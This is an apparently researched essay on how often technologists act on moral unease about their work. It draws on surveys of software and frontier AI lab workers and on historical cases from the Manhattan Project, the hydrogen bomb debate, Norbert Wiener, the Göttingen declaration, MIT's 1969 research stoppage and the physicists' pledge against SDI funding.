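Estimates of retaliation vary just as much. HR Dive reports that in a poll by Blind, an anonymous chat app for employees, 40% of 8,184 tech workers said that HR or a manager had retaliated after they reported an incident. This is about half the Engprax figure, but the incidents did not necessarily concern the ethics of a product, and Blind's users may be unusually unhappy with their employers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found damaged career prospects in 43–57% of whistleblowing cases from 15 industries. It covered only cases documented well enough to study, and neither it nor the polls can show how many people expected retaliation and said nothing.

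Retaliation also makes resignations harder to interpret. An engineer who objects to a product, loses a promotion and then resigns may tell a pollster that she left over the product. She did act, but losing the promotion may have influenced her decision to leave more than her original unease did.

Some people speak up regularly but change little. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 57% saw ethical issues in their employer's software. Of those who saw issues and answered the follow-up questions, 19% rarely or never shared their views with senior colleagues, 25% rarely or never had the ability to intervene, and about 27% said their views rarely or never influenced the final product. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) also found this lack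 of influence.

Olson and colleagues also found that 38% of those who answered had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical, but they did not ask how many refused. The sample was unusual in that white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up over a quarter of it. Answers often differed between such groups, so the overall percentages depend partly on whom the researchers recruited.

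### Staff at the frontier labs

Uneasy technologists at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now attract the most attention, but there is no good estimate of the share who act on their unease. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed a letter in July 2026 as concern about AI grew. Signing is a form of voice, but calculating a rate would require the total number of employees who shared the concern, including those who did not sign, and nobody has published that number.

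AIWI, a nonprofit that works for employee protections in AI, has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University that may supply part of the answer. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the questions cover their concerns, channels for disclosing them and barriers to speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report. Anonymity should make employees franker, but those with something to disclose have more reason to take part, so the results may be more useful for learning what stops people from speaking up than for estimating how many are uneasy.

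In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) reviewed research on AI developers' willingness and ability to influence the technology, and called current research on these developers "limited and often contradictory". The 2019 British figures remain the closest thing to a rate of exit among AI workers, but they predate ChatGPT and cover a broad group, few of whom would have been building frontier models.

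### Why the rates are so far apart

The surveys produce anything from 18% to 90% for the share who act, largely because they count different acts by different people.

| Survey | Whom the percentage describes | What counts as acting | Share | Actual or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Coldicutt | Workers who saw a potentially harmful decision | Anything at all | 90% | Actual |
| Olson and colleagues | Practitioners who saw ethical issues | Telling senior colleagues more than rarely | 81% | Actual |
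| Engprax | Engineers who suspected wrongdoing | Reporting it | About 78% | Actual |
| Zhang and colleagues | Opponents of work on autonomous weapons | Avoiding the project | 75% | Hypothetical |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Concerned students who had applied to implicated companies | Being less likely to apply | 55% | Hypothetical |
| Miller and Coldicutt | Workers who saw a potentially harmful decision | Telling a manager or HR | 47% | Actual |
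| Zhang and colleagues | Opponents of work on autonomous weapons | Resigning or threatening to | 42% | Hypothetical |
| Miklian and Hoelscher | All developers, regretful or not | Refusing or escalating | 26% | Hypothetical |
| Miller and Coldicutt | Workers who saw a potentially harmful decision | Leaving the company | 18% | Actual |

The size of the sacrifice explains much of the order of these figures. In the British survey, which covers the same people and decisions throughout, the share who acted is 90% if any action counts and 18% if only leaving counts. The survey can therefore support a claim that "most" uneasy technologists act or that "few" do, depending on what counts as acting.

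Some hypothetical rates in the table are lower than some actual ones. But the hypothetical questions mostly concern harder acts, such as resigning or defying an instruction, while the highest actual rates are for telling someone, so the comparison is no evidence against the gap between intention and action. A fair test would be to ask people what they would do and then follow them until they faced the choice.

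Concern also differs from remorse. Most of these surveys start from something a worker noticed or opposed, which need not be the worker's own doing. Only Miklian and Hoelscher asked about regret, and they asked in private. The few people who express remorse publicly may well be readier to act than the many who admit regret to a pollster, so we cannot estimate P(restraint | remorse) from these surveys. They also lack a comparison group. In the British survey, only workers who had seen a harmful decision were asked about leaving, so there is no figure for how often untroubled workers left, which in a tight labour market was probably quite often.

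Individual action is a poor measure of how often projects stop. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) collected accounts from 28 AI practitioners. The practitioners described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned, mostly for reasons other than ethics, such as technical problems and lack of resources, and five that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should have been abandoned.

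Public records give a very different impression. Chappidi and Singh also examined 91 abandoned systems from a database of AI incidents and found that ethical concerns contributed to the abandonment of 81. But 85% of those systems were already in use when their owners dropped them, and in 48 cases the pressure came at least partly from users, advocacy groups, journalists or others with a stake in the system. So even when ethical concerns stopped a project, the builders' own unease may have played little part.

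## What did the builders of the atomic bomb do about their unease?

The surveys rarely show whether a person who was worried acted on it. Petitions, memoirs and sworn testimony do show this for a few scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb. In the weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, about 150 of the project's scientists signed petitions asking for limits on the bomb's use. Rotblat, the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds, had already gone by then and had told almost nobody why.

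### A single resignation

Rotblat was uneasy long before he acted. He recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who often came to Rotblat's room to hear the morning BBC news, sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat nevertheless kept working on the project for another nine months. In the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he was very unhappy but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a short cut.

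Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb, and he asked to leave once he learned that Germany would not have one. He seems to have acted less out of guilt than to keep to a condition he had set himself, and it helped that he could find out whether the condition still held.

Leaving was unpleasant for Rotblat. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, had a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat easily refuted most of it, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. During his journey home, a box containing all his research notes and letters vanished from a train, and he never got it back.

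This was clear personal restraint, but colleagues who heard that he was worried about his wife had no reason to reconsider their own work.

### Why the others stayed

Many scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and he later wondered why they did not leave when he did. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some would have waited until Japan surrendered, because they accepted that the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

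He was writing forty years later about people who had made the opposite choice, so he may have judged them harshly. But other participants partly support his account. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes a late interview in which Richard Feynman admitted that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (hearing transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). Feld, who was a graduate student at Los Alamos at the time, remembers in *Why Did We Have to Win It Twice?* that everyone was elated by the news from Hiroshima. Nagasaki shocked him, because he thought the war was already over. People like these had little unease beforehand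 to act on.

Robert Wilson, who headed the research division, questioned the work while the laboratory was still building the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices early in 1945 for a meeting about the bomb's impact. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, then attended and dominated the discussion. About twenty people spent an evening or so asking why they were still building a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten.

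The builders found a new reason to think it was right to finish the bomb and show it to the world. The United Nations was about to hold its founding conference in San Francisco, and they thought it would be bad for the delegates to organize the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed. They also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically.

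Wilson later called this a rationalization, and the dates support him. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, 1945, and the first test of the bomb took place on July 16. The new reason had largely lapsed before the bomb worked, as the German reason had earlier, and the work continued both times. The physicists at the meeting may have been sincere, since a demonstration could still have influenced postwar diplomacy, but unlike Rotblat they had not decided what would make them stop.

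The project would not have stopped on its own either. Byers quotes a record of a March 1945 conversation in which a War Department official asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves had heard of nobody, and thought flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race, but that they would still need to go ahead.

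### Objections through official channels

Most of the organized objection came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked on reactors and plutonium. By 1945 its scientists had solved their main problems, so they had more time to think about the consequences than their colleagues at Los Alamos. But they also had less work left that they could refuse to do, while the scientists at Los Alamos, who could still have delayed the bomb, were mostly too busy to discuss it.

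Seven of the Chicago scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for the Secretary of War. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, they recommended demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. Their case was mainly strategic. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of the weapon. If such control was impossible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw the bomb, so the United States should delay revealing it and extend its lead.

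This argument did not require anyone to stop making bombs, and the delay that Franck and his colleagues wanted would have given the country time to build a large stockpile. A scientist could also oppose dropping the bomb on a city without regretting having built it. Glenn Seaborg, a member of the committee, later defended the whole project to the Academy of Achievement, an American educational foundation. He said that young people who thought the bomb a mistake had not lived through the fear of losing the race to Hitler.

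The Franck Report also came late. The Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators that advised on atomic policy, had agreed on June 1 that the military should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. The committee's four-member scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, considered a demonstration and reported within days that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Army censors later inked out some sentences of the Franck Report, even in the original.

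Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped to start the American project and sat on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president. In the first draft of a petition, dated July 3 and quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, he asked President Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. In a letter sent with it, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that many people condemned Germans for failing to protest Nazi crimes. Some colleagues objected to the petition's wording, and he softened it. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 others in Chicago conceded that atomic attacks might be effective but asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

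Howard Gest, a young chemist at the project's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed a related petition and later searched the archives for all the signatures. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts about 152 on three documents. At least 67 came from Oak Ridge, where the text asked for a demonstration of the bomb and a chance for Japan to surrender.

The petition never reached Truman. Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send it through official channels, so on July 19 he gave it to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves had it delivered to the Secretary of War's office on August 1, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Truman was still abroad, and an assistant put the petition in a secret file. According to an official memorandum that Gest found,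 staff decided that forwarding it would serve no useful purpose, because the proper authorities had settled the question and the scientists had already been able to give their views through the scientific panel.

Compton had also asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory day to day, to poll its scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he meant to poll.

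| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at the least cost in American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
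| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added options 1 and 2 and concluded that 61% wanted to use the bomb on Japan in a military setting. A magazine report in 1960 added options 2 and 3 and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, because each includes the 69 people who chose option 2, a "military demonstration". Daniels did not define the term, which could have meant anything from an explosion over an empty bay to an attack on a naval base. Unease was common, with about 85% wanting something gentler than option 1, but only 13% showed outright opposition by choosing an option that kept the bomb out of the war.

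If Holdren is right that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, then none of the petitioners did. They had little opportunity, because Hiroshima was bombed only three weeks after the final petition. Szilard did not expect to change the decision to use the bomb. He said in 1960 that he had wanted the scientists' objections on record, but the government kept the petition secret until 1958.

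Signing carried some risk. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser the day after Szilard finished his first draft, seeking material to use against Szilard. The petition's archive file also contains two later lists that sort signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate, though the lists alone do not show how anyone used them.

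### After Hiroshima

The bombings turned private doubts into a political movement. Scientists at the project's sites formed associations, which joined over the winter of 1945–46 to form the Federation of American Scientists. Wilson helped organize the Los Alamos association, which called for international control of atomic energy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, edited the movement's journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

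The scientists first fought the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and which reached Congress in October 1945. It would have allowed serving military officers to run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists travelled to Washington, briefed reporters and members of Congress, and testified against it. Oppenheimer, Fermi and other senior figures had initially supported the bill, so much of the opposition came from younger scientists. Truman also lost enthusiasm for the bill, and in August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission.

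Defeating the bill was the movement's clearest success, but it was a success for advocacy rather than restraint, since the new Atomic Energy Commission kept making bombs and kept strict secrecy rules. The scientists also had a professional interest in defeating the bill, because military rules would have governed their research for years. It is hard to tell how much they were driven by horror at Hiroshima and how much by dislike of the army security officers most of them had put up with since 1943.

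International control would have restrained the technology itself. Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* contains the American plan of 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to write. The plan would have put an international agency in charge of dangerous activities and left other research free. American and Soviet negotiators never agreed on a version of it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

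Some scientists also changed their own work. Rotblat took up medical physics and helped found Britain's Atomic Scientists Association, which sent a train around the country with an exhibition on the good and evil sides of nuclear energy. This work led him to collaborate with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which led to the Pugwash Conferences. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Szilard left physics for biology, where he studied how bacteria grow and mutate, and he kept campaigning. Wilson returned to his prewar pacifism and refused all secret work, as some later physicists refused military research.

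It is hard to tell how much restraint these moves show. Most of the senior scientists at Los Alamos left weapons work for universities after the war, whether or not they had qualms. Gest, who had studied bacteria before the war, went back to microbiology, and nothing in his memoir suggests that he did so for reasons of conscience. Wilson's refusal is better evidence, because he made it a standing rule and kept it when others returned as consultants. It damaged his friendship with Oppenheimer, who did not think refusing was a proper response. But Wilson still had a distinguished career and went on to direct Fermilab, a major physics laboratory.

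Forty years after leaving the Manhattan Project, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### What Oppenheimer regretted

Oppenheimer has become the standard example of a remorseful inventor, but his record fits the part badly. In June 1945 he joined in advising direct military use. When Szilard's petition reached Los Alamos, he dissuaded the physicist Edward Teller from circulating it. (Teller later said that he regretted taking this advice, but Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who saw evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along. People can apparently misremember their own misgivings.)

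Oppenheimer made his two famous statements after the war. In a private meeting in October 1945, he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. In a 1947 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said publicly that "the physicists have known sin". The lecture comes closer to expressed remorse, though he was speaking of a whole profession and did not name anything that he or anyone else should have done differently. When asked in Tokyo in 1960, he said that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success, although he did feel bad. He seems to have been troubled by what the bomb had done without wishing he had refused to build it.

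Oppenheimer left Los Alamos in late 1945 but became chairman of the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe praised him for helping to restore the strength of the atomic weapons programme in 1947, the same year Oppenheimer said in a lecture that physicists had "known sin".

Oppenheimer came closest to restraint in October 1949, two months after the Soviet test, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The weapon, then called the "Super", would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion in a form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that it would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and that only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power. All eight members present opposed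 an all-out effort. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted America's commitment not to build it to depend on whether the Soviet Union also renounced it.

In the same report, the committee recommended intensifying work on atomic weapons for battlefield use and urgently studying how to produce more bomb material. Its members wanted more atomic weapons but opposed the Super, arguing in part that the existing stockpile made it unnecessary.

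Oppenheimer was less firm than the report suggests. Days before the meeting, he had written to James Conant, another member, that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. After Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He testified in 1954 that the new programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", as Polenberg records. He also doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known about the design.

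That explains only part of why he changed his mind. The committee had raised technical doubts, but it also put the chance of success within five years at better than even, and its moral objection was to a bomb that worked. A better design should have made that objection more pressing. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* gives another reason, that he had come to think a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable. This fits better with the 1949 report, although the majority argued then that atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

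Oppenheimer's testimony is also somewhat less reliable because he gave it at a hearing on whether he was a security risk. His resistance to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges, so he had a strong reason to present it as technical caution. Under cross-examination, he first suggested that the committee had opposed only a crash programme, then conceded that the annex he signed "opposed the program", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

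The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. Many scientists protested, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that 214 at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago had signed a letter to the commission. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared such treatment might give politically safe advice. But Wilson recalled in his National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that scientific advisers did not resign, despite threats to do so, and that other scientists almost immediately filled the gap Oppenheimer left.

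### Bethe's changes of mind

When Teller invited Bethe to work on the hydrogen bomb in the autumn of 1949, Bethe declined after talking with friends about what a war fought with such weapons would leave behind. Early in 1950 he publicly criticized the programme in a joint statement with other physicists and in a magazine article. That summer, after war broke out in Korea, he joined the programme.

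Bethe testified that he worked on the hydrogen bomb mainly because he hoped to prove it impossible, which he thought would make the United States safer than anything else could. That was a respectable reason, but his work could still help the programme, because calculations good enough to show that a bomb will fail can also show colleagues how to fix it. Once a new design convinced him that the weapon was probably feasible, he felt that America should have it "first and as soon as possible", and he helped to build it.

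Fermi made a similar shift more quickly. He called the Super evil in October 1949, then spent part of the following summer at Los Alamos calculating whether its fuel would burn.

In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe, then 89, called on scientists in all countries to stop developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons. The appeal carried weight because he had been at the centre of the work, but he no longer had a weapons career to give up, so it counts as advocacy. His refusal in 1949 was personal restraint, though it lasted less than a year.

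### Did any of it slow the weapons?

The wartime objections did not delay the atomic bomb. The Army received the Franck Report, the poll and the petition, and dropped the bombs when they were ready. One dissenter, Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, told Truman in person that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. By Gest's account, Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. So the petition probably would not have changed much had it reached the president.

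The hydrogen bomb is a better test, because the government's own advisers opposed it nearly unanimously while it could still be stopped. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the commissioner Lewis Strauss lobbied hard for it, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account of the case. Truman ordered the work to go ahead on January 31, 1950, three months after the advisers objected, and the United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The atomic stockpile grew from a few hundred bombs at most in 1949 to more than a thousand in 1953, in keeping with the advisers' recommendation to produce more.

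Bethe denied that the scientists' reluctance had delayed the programme. He testified that it had no sound design between January 1950 and early 1951, and that extra people could not have sped it up. He was hardly neutral, since he was defending a friend whom officials suspected of causing delay. If he was right, though, ordinary refusals made little difference, because the project lacked an idea, not labour. But a few individuals would then seem much harder to replace. Bethe compared Teller's insight to the discovery of relativity, which nobody could have planned for, and if Teller and Ulam had refused, the delay might have been substantial.

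In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He took this as a reason to go ahead. Four months earlier, Franck and colleagues had argued that delaying the arms race by even a few years was well worth doing.

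## Did later physicists refuse weapons work?

The Manhattan Project scientists had to decide during a war whether to work on the bomb, and most began to worry only when the work was nearly done. Later physicists had more time to decide, and several groups publicly promised not to do certain kinds of military work. There is little sign that they broke these promises, but many of them would not have done that work anyway.

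### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a wartime paper on controlled missiles, he refused. In his reply, which *The Atlantic* published, he said he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of militarists. In January 1947 he also cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was funding the event, as Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

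Wiener appears to have refused military money for the rest of his career. He found it harder to keep his ideas from the military, because he went on publishing and weapons engineers could read his work. His main wartime report on prediction, which grew out of the anti-aircraft problem, came out as an ordinary book in 1949. Even his original refusal withheld little, since Wiener (1947) pointed out in the letter that a government organization owned the paper and that the researcher was free to ask for it there.

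His refusal cut him off from much of the computing research he had helped to inspire. But he had a permanent post and could do mathematics without expensive equipment, so he gave up less than an experimental physicist would have.

### The Göttingen declaration

Ten years later, eighteen West German nuclear scientists objected to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plans to give the army tactical atomic weapons. They first tried to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in private. When Adenauer publicly played down the weapons on 5 April 1957, they concluded that the private effort had failed, according to the University of Göttingen.

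A week later they published the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957). Its signers, who included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, said they would not take part "in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", but promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy. The Spectator (1957) noted that they did not condemn all nuclear weapons and accepted that American ones deterred war. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen signers, describes them as acting together for different reasons.

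*Science and the Military*, a 1988 special issue of the antiwar magazine *Science for the People*, exaggerates in saying that the declaration "completely killed" a German bomb project. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory. Adenauer won an absolute majority five months after the declaration, and in 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with modern weapons, which in practice meant German missiles and aircraft carrying American warheads under American control. Charles de Gaulle stopped West Germany's secret talks with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together when he came to power in France.

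The scientists may still have made a national bomb less attractive, because West Germany had few experienced nuclear physicists and eighteen leading ones would have been hard to replace. But nobody had asked them to build a bomb, and they kept their professorships and civilian research.

### A day without research at MIT

In December 1968, fifty senior MIT professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement about the misuse of science, now the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968). Students and faculty then planned a protest for 4 March 1969 but disagreed about whether to call it a strike. According to Inside Higher Ed, the faculty preferred a one-day research stoppage. They persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection on science and society, according to Bunk. Scientists at many other universities joined in. At Argonne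 National Laboratory, opponents of the protest held a 16-hour "work-in" (Physics Today, 1969).

Scientists who stopped work for one day with their employer's approval gave up little. The protesters put more pressure on MIT over its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. That October the laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper, retired after challenging a new university policy on weapons research, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). Activists soon obtained a memorandum by his successor, Charles Miller, and said it proved that the plan to convert the laboratory to other work was a fraud. Miller denied this, according to Sternhell's *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (1969).

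MIT announced in 1970 that it would give up the laboratory, which became independent in 1973. The laboratory continued its military work and went on to design guidance for Trident submarine missiles. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, its other large military laboratory.

The protests may have had more effect nationally. Pentagon research funding for universities fell by 22% after inflation between 1969 and 1970, and by 1975 it was 48% below its 1969 level. Science for the People credits campus opposition, though Congress had also restricted the Pentagon to funding research with a specific military purpose. But by 1986 funding was more than double its 1977 level.

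### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that critics called Star Wars. In 1985 its science office began offering money to universities. The office's head, James Ionson, had claimed that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and influence Congress to pay more, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

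Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois decided not to lend their prestige to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to Physics Today, two of the four organizers were David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student. Signers of the final pledge, reprinted in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018), called the programme "ill-conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was impossible, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that the money would bring secrecy into universities. They warned that researchers who opposed SDI but took its money would still help to make it politically acceptable.

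The physicists felt this unease in advance, and it was only partly moral. Physics Today reported that Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, thought the idea of a foolproof shield offended physicists' scientific judgement more than their morals.

The pledge spread quickly. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments, according to a 1986 report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*. By the start of 1988, the American total had passed 7,000.

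At Illinois, 53 of 73 physics faculty had signed the pledge by the end of September 1985. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 mathematicians had signed by October, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985).

People who sign a pledge are a biased sample, but physicists in a random poll of 549 also thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, by 54% to 29%. Yet 77% favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, which signers had pledged not to do with SDI money. Many physicists evidently disliked the programme without thinking it wrong to take part.

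### How many signers had anything to give up?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the signers with later SDI grant holders, so the number who turned down money is unknown. SDI funding for universities reached $133.4 million in 1986, in 1982 prices. If each professor's grant was worth $100,000 a year, that would have supported about 1,330 professors. By this rough estimate, at most 36% of the 3,700 faculty signers could have held a grant at one time, even if signers had received all the money. Smaller grants would raise that limit, but many of the likely recipients were engineers, who were less inclined to sign.

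The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts, mostly in fields such as microwave devices and particle beams. The petition won less support among engineers at Illinois than at Cornell. Support for it seems to have been strongest among physicists and mathematicians, many of whom had little prospect of an SDI grant.

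In May 1986, graduate students made up 43% of the signers, and most students depend on a supervisor's grant. *Interface with the Public*, an American Physical Society ethics exercise, raises the question of whether a student with no plans to seek funding misleads people by pledging to refuse SDI money. Such a student's signature still expresses an honest opinion, but it is almost no evidence of what the student would give up.

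Two signers, both Princeton professors, told reporters that other research money was getting tight and that those who refused SDI funds would probably lose by it.

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories seem to have shared many of the professors' doubts about SDI, but refusing the work could mean losing their jobs. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, explained that for them a promise not to work on SDI would amount to saying they wanted to quit. Instead of seeking such a promise, the organizers wrote to Congress asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research, and 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists signed.

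A few people gave up something substantial, and Science for the People collected their stories. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Harrison Barrett, a physicist in Arizona, abandoned optical computing after twenty years because the military had become so interested in it, and concentrated on medical imaging.

Richard Ruquist had done defence work for 27 years, most recently at a contractor heavily involved in SDI. In 1986 his own calculations convinced him that the missile shield would be vulnerable, but he stayed because deployment seemed decades away, a decision he later called "somewhat dishonest". He left in 1987, after the defence secretary announced plans to deploy a system within five to ten years.

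### What happened to the programme

SDI received $1.0 billion in 1984, according to Hale's 1987 testimony to Congress (*Statement of Robert F. Hale*), and its budget kept growing. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* gives the later figures.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
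| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |

Congress made the first of these cuts before the pledge existed. The deepest came in 1987 and 1988, which fits the view that the scientists had some influence. But Congress was also trying to reduce the deficit, and the administration was asking for much more money. One congressional aide could not say how much the boycott had contributed, only that "it all adds up". An SDI spokesman said in 1987 that there had been no impact, although the programme's director, James Abrahamson, had admitted a year earlier that the signature campaign was having a lot of impact.

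If recruitment suffered at all, it was in the quality of the scientists. SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, the pledge's first full year, then fell to $101.3 million. Ionson had wanted the country's most brilliant minds, but when many of them refused, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". His colleague Simon Worden noted that very little SDI work was basic research anyway. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an engineer at Cornell, where the pledge began, used SDI money to research growing semiconductor crystals.

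The United States never built the missile shield Reagan proposed. Its technical problems and the end of the Cold War explain this at least as well as the boycott does.

### Those who stayed at Livermore

The Livermore laboratory in California designed nuclear weapons and did some of the most ambitious SDI research. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, began studying its scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He found that many were politically liberal or went to church, and that some had opposed the Vietnam War.

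The designers usually answered moral doubts by saying that they built nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Some thought working on conventional weapons was worse, because armies do use those. They tended to treat the ethics of the job as a private matter for each person to settle when joining, and rarely debated it at work. Secrecy also made it hard to talk to family or friends. Gusterson compares nuclear tests to initiation rites, in which young designers proved themselves and came to feel that people could control the weapons.

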